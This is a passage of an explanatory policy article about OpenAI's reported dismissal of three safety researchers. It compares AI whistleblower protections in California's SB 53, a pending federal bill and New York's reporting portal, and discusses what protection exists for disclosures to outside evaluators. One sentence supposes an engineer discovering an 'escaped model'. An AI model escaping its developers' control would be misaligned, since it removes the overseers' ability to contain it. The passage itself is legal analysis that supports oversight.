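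They also asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi called the clarity of those rules a key early test. OpenAI partly met the request in its November terms with Apollo, which rule out private conversations with unapproved staff.

### What an independent judge would need

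OpenAI's October statements did not identify the information that the researchers had allegedly mishandled, or say whether the company had told them about the further breach of trust. The source of the leak also remained publicly unidentified. An independent judge of the dispute would need to see at least:

- OpenAI's rules on outside contacts and messaging apps as they stood that summer, and what managers had told staff about them;
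- Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and the terms on which METR and Greenblatt worked, including any promise of secrecy;
- the messages and documents that OpenAI considers violations, to compare with the permissions and with the article of 1 September;
- Wang's requests to remove her email access, and the log of what she opened;
- the investigators' report, with records of who decided on the dismissals, when and why;
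- how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things but had not criticised the company.

Some of this would reveal the design of OpenAI's models, but a judge could read it in private. The researchers could normally see their own messages without learning new secrets.

The disappearing messages would be harder to assess. Missing records count against a trustee because he had a duty to keep them, so the judge would have to ask whether the researchers had a similar duty. Korbak says such messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If OpenAI had clearly told staff to keep work conversations on approved systems, the missing messages would count more heavily against the researchers, but they would not prove a leak.

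Proof that an employee broke a rule would not establish the company's motive either, because a company may punish a real breach only when the person responsible is a nuisance. Under SB 53, if a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This test resembles Lord Sumption's question about directors who act from several motives. But it helps an employee only if the law protected her disclosure.

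### Who the law protects

The table compares California's law, the main federal bill and New York's arrangements. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal. The state's employment law provides most of the protection from dismissal for people who use the portal.

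| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The portal is for people with inside knowledge; employment law covers current and former employees and individual contractors |
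| Whom they may tell | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer with power to act | The Attorney General through the portal; employment law covers supervisors and public bodies |
| What they must reasonably believe | That there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | That there is a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Under employment law, that there is a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
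| Outside evaluators and the press | Not listed as recipients | Not listed as recipients | Not listed as recipients |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a danger. An engineer who finds an escaped model while repairing a server may not count as a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise the requirement that a danger reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Their objection is fair for reports of danger, but a covered employee who reports that her company has misled the public about its safety rules doesn't have to meet the threshold, because misleading the public in this way would itself breach SB 53. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

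The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers more people and less serious dangers. An employee who won her case would get her job back and double the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive her rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. Double back pay may not include unvested equity, which can be a large part of an employee's pay. The bill also has no specific protection for foreign employees who could lose their visas along with their jobs.

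They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employer could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee had nothing to report. They say she would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, which overstates the problem somewhat, because the bill protects reports of conduct she reasonably believes is a violation. The wording is a bigger problem for early warnings, because someone who discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager at noon can't easily say the company has already failed to respond.

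#### Talking to evaluators

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who confides in an outside evaluator. Balesni's conversations with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive might count as internal reports under the federal bill, if he reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with a danger. The same warning sent to Greenblatt probably would not count. The bill does protect a report to someone "working for the employer" who seems to have authority to investigate. A paid evaluator might fit that description better than METR, which is more independent because it takes no payment.

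The evaluators' own staff have a related problem. If a METR employee told a regulator that OpenAI had misrepresented its test results, the bill would stop METR from dismissing her, but it might not stop OpenAI from demanding her removal from the project, because OpenAI doesn't employ her. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and would treat the developer as an employer for this purpose. They point out that Congress has already given similar protection to employees of federal contractors.

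They would also protect public disclosure of unclassified information if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Those conditions seem right for the press but too strict for an evaluator who has promised secrecy. A law could protect disclosures to evaluators whom the developer has already admitted or a regulator has approved, if they are bound to keep hazardous details secret. Protecting disclosures to every group that calls itself a safety organisation would be unwise, because a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could set one up.

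New York's portal doesn't fill this gap, because reports go only to the Attorney General's office. It is also less useful to an employee in San Francisco, because New York's employment law may not cover them and SB 53 does not list another state's attorney general among the recipients of protected disclosures. The New York Attorney General may have little power to act on a danger that breaks no law, although the state's RAISE Act will give the office more power from January 2027.

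#### The bill's progress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

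Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still circulating proposed additions to the defence bill. Unless Congress passes the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
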